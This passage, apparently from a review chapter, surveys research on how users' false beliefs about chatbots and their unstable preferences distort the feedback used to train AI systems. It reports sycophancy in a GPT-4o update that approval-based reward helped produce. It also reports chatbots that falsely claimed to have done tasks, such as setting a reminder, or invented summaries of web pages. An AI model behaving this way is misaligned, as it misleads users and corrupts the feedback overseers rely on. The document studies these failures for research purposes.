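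A developer can also change how people answer without changing their beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried this with the grid delivery game. The researchers taught everyone the game's rules and rewards, so there was no false belief to correct. They then trained ten people to judge clips by partial return, which counts only the rewards, and ten others by regret, which measures the quality of the decisions. Each group's answers fitted the rule it had learned better than the answers of ten untrained people did (p < 0.01).

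When the researchers repeated the training with new participants and then gave them a different game, only the training on partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. The training on regret also had less room to change people's answers, because they were already fairly close to regret without training.

Changing the question had a weaker effect. People asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making did not significantly move people towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping they would think about where the vehicle ended up. Their answers moved significantly towards regret instead. Each group in these tests had only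 nine or ten people, so small effects would have been hard to detect.

Training people to use partial return might reduce the harm from false beliefs about what an AI will do next, because partial return ignores everything after the clip. Someone who judged the overtaking clip this way wouldn't need to predict how the car would drive tomorrow. But if she correctly expected the car to crash, her answer would no longer reflect that. Partial return also led to comparatively poor learned rewards in the first delivery game, even though people had followed it as intended. The experiments did not include people with false beliefs, so they can't show whether the benefit would outweigh these drawbacks.

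### When there may be no preference to recover

Some answers may not express a stable preference, although this section has so far treated each one as a preference that a false belief may have distorted.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a method from psychology that reveals "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has switched your choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 switches (9%).

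Their explanations suggest they remembered more than this figure implies. In 69 cases, they described the answer they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42, they defended the switched answer using details from it. The remaining 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer.

The experiment does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary. People may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they preferred, especially when the page shows only one. If they saw both again, they might make the same choice. Wu did not repeat the comparisons and suggests doing so in future work.

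Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the preferences reversed, to see what effect unstable answers would have. Reversing 10% of them at random reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Reversing 30% at random changed which response that model scored higher in about 20% of test pairs. This rose to 40% when the reversed 30% were the closest calls. People's answers are probably also least stable on close calls, so unstable answers could do more damage than the same number of random reversals.

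Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the survey-research term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no real opinion. They looked for people who had rated the same chatbot exchange more than once. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, though the reply was just a simple greeting and offer of help.

The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% is not an estimate of how much feedback in general is meaningless. In the full set of very similar exchanges from this dataset, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other about 80% of the time.

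In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that inconsistency is more than random noise. But if most requests were harmful, careless clicking could produce the same pattern, because random ratings average about 50. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

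Unstable answers cannot easily explain the results of the elf experiment. If people had answered at random, those who read about slippery ground would have chosen the same routes, on average, as those who read about stable ground. But part of the direct effect could come from preferences that people construct on the spot, because "BE CAREFUL!" makes people think of danger whatever they believe about the ground.

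False beliefs can also make preferences look unstable. One person in the second dataset gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the requests equivalent and conclude that she was responding to the wording. But the request she rated 0 asked for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", and someone who knows little about reactors might take that for a way to save energy. She may have had a stable wish to avoid a nuclear accident and a false belief about what one of the requests would lead to.

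If she misunderstood the request, a learner that models her belief can still infer what she wants. If she has no stable view, any value the learner infers from her rating will be partly made up. The developer could test which is true by explaining what each plan would do to the reactor, asking her to rate both again, and repeating the question later in different words. If both ratings rise to about 100 and stay there, her belief was probably the problem. If they still change with the wording, correcting her belief has not been enough to reveal a stable preference.

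## Experiments on relying on AI too much or too little

People show what they think of an AI by how they use it as well as by how they rate it. One user copies a chatbot's answer into an email, while another ignores it and looks the question up elsewhere. Researchers call following an AI's advice "reliance", and a developer with access to the logs could easily treat it as a sign of what users want.

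### Following advice that is right or wrong

A person relies on an AI appropriately when she follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which means following wrong advice, from underreliance, which means rejecting right advice.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both. They gave 604 people eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer and an explanation from a made-up chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

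| | Person gives Theta's answer | Person gives the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theta is right | Appropriate reliance: 70.7% | Underreliance: 29.3% |
| Theta is wrong | Overreliance: 79.7% | Appropriate self-reliance: 20.3% |

People agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the wrong answers matched what people already believed.

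Agreement is a flawed measure of reliance because it counts everyone whose answer matches the AI's, including people who would have given that answer anyway. On a question with two options, someone who ignored Theta and guessed would agree with it half the time. Other researchers therefore have people answer before they see the advice, and count how often those who disagreed with the AI switch to its answer. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's estimate as a fraction of the distance between that estimate and their first guess. If someone first guesses 100, sees that the AI's estimate is 200 and settles on 140, the weight is 0.4.

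The table also applies to one answer at a time. Someone who always follows an assistant that is right 95% of the time will be counted as overrelying on one question in twenty, although her habit may be sensible. Researchers need many answers to show that a person relies on an AI more than its performance warrants.

Many requests to chatbots have no correct answer to compare with, so for these Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes. A person overrelies if she follows the advice and does not get what she wanted, and she underrelies if she ignores it when only following it would have worked. This test is reasonable for an experimenter who knows what the person wanted, but it doesn't help a value learning system, which would need to know her values before it could tell whether she had relied too much.

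### Why reliance is weak evidence of values

Whether someone relies on an AI depends on how accurate she thinks it is, how well she thinks she would do without it, and what she stands to gain or lose. She may also just want to save time. Suppose she thinks an answer is right with probability p, a mistake would cost her L, and checking the answer would cost her c and always reveal the truth. She will skip the check if

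(1 − p) · L < c

Suppose a user loses 10 points if she accepts a mistake by the AI and 1 point if she checks its answer. If she thinks the AI is right 95% of the time, she doesn't check, because she expects to lose only 0.5 points by accepting the answer. If the AI is really right only 70% of the time, she loses 3 points on average. A learning algorithm that assumes she knows the true rate, and is given the loss from checking, will infer from her choice that she loses less than about 3.3 points from a mistake, a third of the real figure.

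If the error is reversed, she believes the AI is right 70% of the time when it is actually right 95% of the time. She checks every answer because she expects to lose an average of 3 on each one she leaves unchecked. The learner infers that she must lose more than 20 from a mistake, at least twice the real figure. Ruth also relies too little on her booking assistant because she underrates it.

### How people guess what an AI can do

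Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this with a "human generalization function", which gives how strongly a person believes a model will answer one question correctly once they have seen its answer to another.

Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes fairly well. For instance, a wrong answer to a chemistry question was likely to change what people expected on a question about metabolism.

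A more capable model can serve people worse if it misleads them about where it will succeed. In one of the paper's examples, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She assumes that the second model can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

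Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored people's expectations with

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

where b is the person's belief that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. Someone with these stakes should use the model only if b is at least α / (1 + α). They then divided the average score by the highest possible one.

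At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. At 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca. These results are the basis for the claim that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that claim is slight. At the 99% threshold, α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's ability to answer the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that, on the questions each model fails, people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca roughly 61%. These beliefs are also the small language model's predictions, since nobody reported beliefs about GPT-4 or Alpaca. The likely mechanism is simple, though. A capable model usually gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations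 even for questions it will fail.

All eight models are long out of date, and errors have become harder to find. For the experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned to use questions that chatbots had recently failed, but newer chatbots could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves. Today's users therefore see fewer errors from which to learn where chatbots are likely to fail.

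### Confident wording in four languages

People also judge an answer by how sure it sounds. This can create a calibration gap, a difference between how likely an answer is to be right and how likely people think it is. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied one cause of this gap, the use of phrases such as "I think" and "I'm 100% sure".

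They had three models from 2024 answer exam questions in several languages and include such a phrase in each answer. Separately, they recruited 45 bilingual people for each language other than English. These people saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on that answer or look up the answer themselves. The table covers the most confident phrases.

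| Language | Confident answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | Confident answers that were wrong, Llama-3.1-8B | People relied on confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 38.0% | 66.3% |
| French | 16.0% | 62.7% | 54.5% |
| German | 15.4% | 76.8% | 61.9% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 69.6% | 78.9% |

The models followed the habits of each language and hedged much more in Japanese than in English. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because they took the hedge as politeness, so the extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers from relying on the AI too much. People also tended to rely on plain statements, with no phrase expressing confidence or doubt, even more than on confident ones.

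Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of overreliance by multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation combines results from two different sets of questions, and it leaves out underreliance. GPT-4o's confident English answers were right 89% of the time, but people relied on confident English phrases only 66% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's confident Japanese answers were right 30% of the time, but people relied on confident Japanese phrases 79% of the time. The same reliance on the same phrases can be too cautious with one model and reckless with another, and people can't tell from the phrases which model they are using.

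### Warm chatbots and companions

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

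Warm wording roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030). It raised the odds that they agreed when the chatbot was right by almost as much, though this was not quite significant (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people agree more in general. Warm wording did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

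Easy access to a search engine did not solve the problem, because people differed so much in whether they used it. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The question they were answering made almost no difference to whether they visited websites. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to do so.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people's ideas about what an AI is change how much they rely on it. Before answering questions, people watched a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or they watched no video. In an earlier study with the same videos, people who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to language models, such as having intentions (2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 in the other groups). In the later study, Chen and colleagues replicated this effect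 but found no overall effect on reliance. All four groups agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time.

The machine video made people more alert to contradictions. For example, one of Theta's answers stated that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there was completely banned. People who had watched the machine video agreed with inconsistent answers like this 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. In the earlier study, people who watched the tool video trusted the models' outputs more than those who watched the companion video. People seem to judge whether an AI is accurate separately from whether it has a mind.

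### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn from an assistant's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first two experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for whichever answer they had assigned.

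On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer. In the third experiment, some people saw only a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer without reasons.

| Last question | Correct answers shown after each question? | Assistant right before | Right half the time | Wrong before |
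|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: least sure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: least sure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

The 61% is strikingly high for people who had just seen the assistant be wrong four times, but they could hardly answer the last question themselves. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. On the fourth question, where people had been confident, the same assistant changed only 35% of people's minds. It was also right on the last question half the time, so some people who switched moved to the correct answer. Across all three groups, the last conversation raised average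 confidence from 21 to 76 out of 100, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Experiment 3 is a cleaner test of overreliance. The last question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to it. Without feedback, the assistant's accuracy on the earlier questions made no significant difference, and 48% of people gave up a correct answer even when the assistant had been wrong every time. With feedback, that fell to 21%. But when the assistant had been right on all four earlier questions, feedback showed people that it was reliable, and they made more mistakes on the fifth (67%, against 38% without feedback).

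People without feedback were harder to persuade when the assistant was wrong. During the first four conversations in Experiment 3, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted a false claim did not become warier of the assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

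The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, both instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone saw the correct answers. Over all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A good record helped only the AI. On the last question, 90% switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers with the same records, the figures were 51% and 45%.

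Nobody told participants who was advising them, so this is not evidence that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI. Nearly everyone with an AI adviser guessed correctly, but 53% of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they switched. What the advisers wrote is a better explanation. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and the AI rarely made false statements when it was defending a true answer. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of such conversations, for example by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

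Outside the laboratory, an assistant seldom deliberately argues for a false answer, and nobody is wrong five times in a row by design. The participants also had only five short conversations and earned nothing for correct answers. People with money or health at stake might check more, but they would often have to find the correct answers themselves, and the experiments suggest that few people learn much about an assistant's reliability without knowing those answers.

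### When people reject correct advice

The one-line hints in Experiment 3 produced less overreliance than the conversations but a great deal of underreliance. Some of the people who saw the correct answers received hints that were always right. When a hint contradicted them, 32% accepted it on the first question and only 28% on the fourth, after three correct hints. In conversation, an assistant with the same record persuaded 74% on the first question and 90% on the fourth. Each percentage is based on a few dozen answers at most, but the gap is large. Reasons make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

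Some people kept a wrong answer even after hearing good reasons for the right one. On the last question of the fourth experiment, 22% of people advised by GPT-5 did so, as did 35% of those with a human adviser.

A low opinion of the AI's ability can have the same effect. In the experiment on warm wording, people rated how difficult each question was for the chatbot. When the chatbot was right, a difficulty rating one standard deviation higher went with about 80% lower odds of accepting its answer. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people wrongly assumed some questions were too hard for it. But people gave these ratings after answering, so rejecting the chatbot's answer may have led them to rate the question as harder. For example, someone who had found a different answer online would naturally decide that the question had been too hard for the chatbot.

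Yazan and colleagues also count people who checked every answer as underreliant. That seems too harsh, because the chatbot was wrong half the time. Checking a correct answer takes some effort, but under the table's definition it is underreliance only if the person then rejects the answer.

Past mistakes can make people avoid an AI that would now help them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Data on how people generalise from an AI's answers suggest one way this could happen. Vafa and colleagues estimate that people are more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). People may also generalise too widely from a mistake. If a model fails an easy question about colours, they tend to doubt it on hard chemistry, although a correct answer about colours would hardly have raised their confidence in its chemistry. A user who remembers one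 silly mistake may therefore stop asking for help with tasks the AI does well.

### What a learner would wrongly infer

In Experiment 2, people accepted the last answer from an assistant that had always been wrong as often as they accepted the last answer from one that had always been right. If a developer trained assistants on whether users accept their answers, both assistants would earn the same reward on that question. A learner that assumed people knew each assistant's record would infer that people don't care whether answers are correct.

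A learner can make the opposite mistake when a user rejects its hints. If she keeps turning down short, correct answers and the learner assumes she knows they are correct, it will infer that she likes working things out for herself, as Anna really does with her trips. It may then stop offering answers she would have been glad to have. If she accepts the same answers when they come with a long argument, it may infer that she enjoys long arguments, when she only needs a reason to believe the answers.

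A preference for warm wording is harder to interpret, because some people do like a friendly chatbot, but warmth may also make an answer seem more believable. A developer could separate these explanations by showing users a warm and a neutral version of an answer they already know is correct. If they still choose the warm one, they probably like the warmth itself. Otherwise, they probably preferred it because it made the answer more believable.

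In the bilingual experiment, each participant answered in both languages and presumably minded mistakes equally in both, but relied more readily on answers in Japanese. A learner that compared users across languages could therefore misjudge a whole group, concluding that Japanese speakers mind mistakes less. The link with trust suggests that many people who never check the chatbot's answers expect them to be right, but a learner might infer that they don't care about accuracy.

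A learner that allows for false beliefs can still attribute the wrong belief to a person. In Experiment 1, people whose assistant had always been wrong rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just switched to its answer. From the switch alone, the learner would infer that they considered the assistant reliable. Many of them probably distrusted the assistant but found this particular argument convincing. To interpret a switch, the learner needs an estimate of how likely the person thought that one answer was to be right, which a general question about trust in the assistant would not reveal.

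## Interviews, surveys and chat logs on how people understand chatbots

How people use an AI is only indirect evidence of what they believe about it, so researchers also interview them, ask them to draw how a chatbot works, have them think aloud while using one, or search chat logs for false assumptions. The results are hard to compare. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, points out that each method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is. Many of the studies also use small samples of young people. These studies can show that a belief exists and how it affects what people do, but not how common it is.

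### A search engine with citations

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser. The students knew other chatbots or voice assistants but had not used Copilot. They thought aloud while they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out.

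Most of them thought that Copilot ran a web search and summarised the results. This is close to the truth, since Copilot does base its answers on a search. They also widely agreed that it chose information by popularity, but meant different things by this. Some thought it used the top search results or the pages with the most clicks. Others thought it repeated whatever most pages agreed on. One student believed that earlier users had told the AI which answers were good and that it had taught itself from their responses.

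The students said they would check anything that mattered, but a citation often reassured them enough that they didn't open it. When one student asked about the drawbacks of thyme, a citation in the answer led to a course on talking to people in distress, which uses "Sage and Thyme" as a memory aid. The student had judged the answer correct because it sounded logical, but then wondered whether it was true.

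A developer who sees that users prefer answers with citations might conclude that users want to check the sources. Some do, but others only want a true answer and take the citation as proof. An AI trained on their approval could satisfy them with citations that don't support the answer.

When Copilot gave a poor answer, the students often blamed the way they had worded their question. They had picked up conflicting rules about prompting from friends, social media and trial and error. Some wrote long prompts because they thought more detail produced more detailed answers, while others wrote short ones because they thought Copilot missed details in long prompts. Someone who blames herself for a bad answer has less reason to give it a thumbs-down, so a system that learns from ratings may receive fewer complaints than its answers deserve.

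### What chatbots remember and learn from

People also disagree about what happens to the things they tell a chatbot. In interviews reported in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some people thought a chatbot remembered things only within one chat window. Others thought its memory was part of its training data or actively processed information, and many admitted they didn't know how it worked. Those who thought memory was limited to one window sometimes opened a new chat to make the AI forget an instruction that had gone wrong. This may not work if the product carries memories between chats, and the user may think the AI is ignoring her.

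In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), 21 people went through most of a hotel booking with two chatbots, using made-up personal details, and then drew where they thought the data went. Gemini searched for hotels with Google's own tool, while ChatGPT used one made by Expedia, a separate company. Participants drew simpler and more consistent pictures of ChatGPT's arrangement and trusted it more, although people usually trust a company's own services more than a third party's. A learner that assumed their choice of chatbot was informed could easily mistake this trust for a lack of concern about sharing data with a second company.

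*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey on how privacy controls affect people's willingness to confide in a chatbot. The 354 participants were Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each read descriptions of four of nine controls and rated how each control would change their willingness to use a chatbot and how protected they would feel.

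People preferred being able to delete conversations or their whole account. The option to keep conversations out of training made them feel least protected. Its odds of being rated above any given point on the scale were a quarter of those for deleting conversations. Some people didn't know whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others hadn't considered that their data might be used for training until they saw the option, and they doubted that opting out would work.

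Local processing, which keeps the computation on the user's own device, got the lowest willingness ratings. Comments from 33 people, roughly a fifth of those who rated it, showed confusion about what it meant. One thought it would let her continue a conversation on another device, which is nearly the opposite of what it does.

A learner that assumes people understood what they were rating will infer from these ratings that they care more about deleting a conversation than about keeping it on their own device or out of training. But deleting a conversation does not undo any training that has already used it. Some of these people may have wanted the strongest protection available and failed to recognise it.

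The same wish for privacy can lead people to opposite choices about logging in. In their comments, 121 people described an account as a locked container that kept others out, while 110 felt safer if nothing linked them to the conversation. Kwesi and colleagues call these views irreconcilable, but they may reflect different fears, since a password protects against a prying husband and anonymity protects against the company or a court. A learner that treated logging in as a sign of caring about privacy would misjudge about half of these people.

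Another 59 people (16.7%) thought that no control could really protect them. If they never change their privacy settings, they will look indifferent to privacy in the usage data, even though some care about it a great deal.

### Why people think a chatbot flatters them

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular users, all under 30, about 11 kinds of manipulative reply, including flattery, false credentials and unrequested product recommendations. For each kind, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral reply to the same message and said whether either seemed manipulative, which they preferred and who was responsible.

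In interviews by Shi and colleagues, almost everyone noticed the product recommendations (31 of 34) and the chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor (29), but only 17 found the flattery manipulative. Some of the others took it for politeness, and one woman who knew little about AI said she would believe a chatbot that placed her in the top 1 or 2% for intelligence. Shi and colleagues report that people recognised manipulation in 310 of 374 cases, but their average of 7.5 out of 11 per person comes to only about 255. The higher figure may include cases where people agreed only after the interviewer had explained what to look for.

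Many of those who noticed something suspected a commercial motive. One thought the chatbot echoed people's views to keep them engaged. More people held the company responsible than the model for the false credentials (22 against 8), but slightly more held the model responsible for a list of invented references (13 against 11).

The students who used Copilot also looked for motives behind its answers. Several suspected that websites had paid to appear in them. One thought Copilot was not allowed to give its opinion of a person in the news and had slipped in an article that reflected that opinion.

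Experience seems to affect how people interpret a chatbot's nonsensical replies. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people with a computing background or a lot of practice treated such replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord, and some found this frightening. Two people might therefore give the same reply a thumbs-down for different reasons, one because it was wrong and the other because it seemed to reveal hostile intent.

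### Eight misconceptions in programming conversations

Unlike interviews, which depend on what people can put into words, chat logs show what people ask for. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* searched chat logs for requests that made sense only if the chatbot could do something it couldn't.

The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and could only read and write text. It could not open web pages, run programs or recall earlier conversations, so the researchers could tell for certain which of the users' expectations were wrong.

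The researchers began with 11,429 English conversations containing Python code. Two language models screened these for eight kinds of misconception and flagged 957. A third model then labelled the flagged conversations, and a researcher checked every label it could provide. After the team removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained, of which 450 contained at least one of the eight misconceptions.

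| Misconception | What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The chatbot can open a link or read a live web page | 221 |
| Algebra | It works out sums and equations as a calculator does | 85 |
| Code execution | It can run a program | 84 |
| Non-text output | It can produce a picture, a plot, sound or video | 62 |
| Session memory | It remembers an earlier conversation | 8 |
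| Local machine access | It can do things on the user's computer | 7 |
| Continuous training | It knows the latest versions of software | 6 |
| Clear session | A command such as "clear" resets the conversation | 5 |

The 450 conversations are 60% of those that remained after screening, but that percentage doesn't measure how common misconceptions are among users. They make up about 4% of the original 11,429, which is probably too low an estimate because the screening may have missed some. Using a broader list, the researchers found signs of misconceptions in 50 of an earlier random sample of 500.

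The researchers also had to infer users' beliefs from the wording of their requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to run a program may expect it to do so, may be testing it, or may have pasted in a homework question without thinking about who would run the code. At least 79 of the 450 conversations looked like coursework. The team dropped some categories because they couldn't agree on what users meant. For example, a user who asks whether her code will "work" may expect the chatbot to run it or only to read it through.

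The chatbot often did little to correct these expectations. Only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%) contained an explicit refusal, though the search relied on set phrases and would have missed indirect refusals. In other cases, the chatbot answered with a caveat, offered a program instead of the result, or gave an answer without saying how it got it. Sometimes it falsely claimed to have done what the user asked. When one user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, the chatbot replied that it had set one.

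Refusals were most common when people asked for pictures and other non-text output (62.9%) and much less common when they asked the chatbot to use the internet (25.3%). A text-only chatbot can easily make up a summary of a web page but can hardly fake a picture. The labelling rules also explain part of the difference. The researchers did not count a request for a plot as a misconception if the person seemed happy to receive a program that would draw it, so they excluded many requests that the chatbot had handled without refusing.

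Misconceptions that the chatbot's replies could hide also seemed to last longer. The researchers counted each internet address as one person and found that 26 of the 144 people who expected the chatbot to have internet access (18%) did so in more than one conversation. Each of the 62 requests for non-text output came from a different address. People may have learned from the obvious failures, or they may have stopped using the chatbot after one and so dropped out of the data.

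Anyone who believed an invented summary and rated it highly would have been like an evaluator who cannot see what the AI did.

This method finds only people who expect too much of the chatbot. It misses someone who thinks the chatbot can't open her spreadsheet and so pastes in ten rows, because nothing in her request looks wrong. Such underestimates probably matter more now than in 2023, because many chatbots can open files, search the web and run code. They are also the errors a value learning system is most likely to mistake for preferences, because the user never asks for what she would have liked better.

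### Who decides that a belief is mistaken

Disputes about what a chatbot can access are easy to settle. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks a coding agent can't read the files listed in her .gitignore, which specifies what to leave out of a project's shared history. She can test this by asking the agent to open one. If she is wrong, the agent may send her passwords to another company.

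Beliefs about memory are harder to judge because "memory" can mean several things. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes what a model learned in training, what it can read in the current conversation, and what the product stores elsewhere. Lin considers it a mistake to believe either that chatbots remember everything about their users or that they remember nothing. The students who complained that Copilot didn't know them were right about that product at the time, but the same belief could be false of another chatbot with different settings.

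The other misconceptions Lin lists concern autocomplete, averaging, copying, safety training and understanding. He thinks people treat a true observation as a complete theory. Language models learn by predicting the next word, for example, but it doesn't follow that a product with search and other tools is "just autocomplete". Lin rejects both the claim that models think as humans do and the claim that they understand nothing. He recommends describing which tasks a system can do reliably and not treating its fluency as evidence of beliefs or desires.

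Others disagree with Lin about which beliefs are mistaken. Two academic publishers, Sage and the Association for Psychological Science, tell authors that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin uses this statement as an example of the misconception because it treats such thinking as something a system has either completely or not at all. The critics who called language models "stochastic parrots" argued that the models string words together without reference to meaning. Anyone who accepts that argument will regard "it doesn't understand anything" as correct.

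Lin has good grounds for rejecting a slogan when it leads to a false prediction, such as that a model can't solve a new problem. His examples do not settle whether reliable performance amounts to understanding, because that depends on what understanding is. A developer who used his taxonomy to grade users' answers would be taking a side in a philosophical dispute.

Shi and colleagues state that they do not attribute intent to language models, yet many of their participants blamed the model for what it wrote. Some of these people may have believed that it meant to deceive them, while others may have been speaking loosely, as people do when they blame a car for not starting. Shi and colleagues also decided in advance which replies were manipulative, so they counted a participant who saw nothing wrong with a compliment as having missed the manipulation, although she may have disagreed that the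 compliment was manipulative.

The programming study mentions a more practical standard from research on teaching, under which an understanding is a misconception if it is inadequate for many of the things a person needs to do. Developers who use this standard can often avoid the philosophical question. If a user believes that her chatbot understands her, the developer can ask what she expects it to do as a result. She may expect it to remember her illness next week or to notice when she is being sarcastic, and the developer can test whether it does.

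To interpret a user's feedback, a learning system must account for what she believes, whether or not it is true. If she apologises to a chatbot because she thinks she has hurt it, her apology is evidence that she cares about not causing hurt, whether or not the chatbot can be hurt. The truth of her belief matters only when the developer wants to know how she would behave if she were better informed, which is hard to establish because experts disagree about whether chatbots can be hurt.

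### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Ratings in a product used by millions of people mix all these beliefs together, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how such ratings can mislead a developer. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

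Before release, OpenAI's own tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

Users' ratings, recorded as clicks, had already served as a reward in training. The company then measured trial users' approval partly by the same kind of click, and that approval helped persuade it to release the update. The trial couldn't reveal any errors that its measure of approval shared with the training reward.

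It is unclear how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people later find out that a reply misled them, but it will help less if they never find out.

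### How users rated conversations that may have misled them

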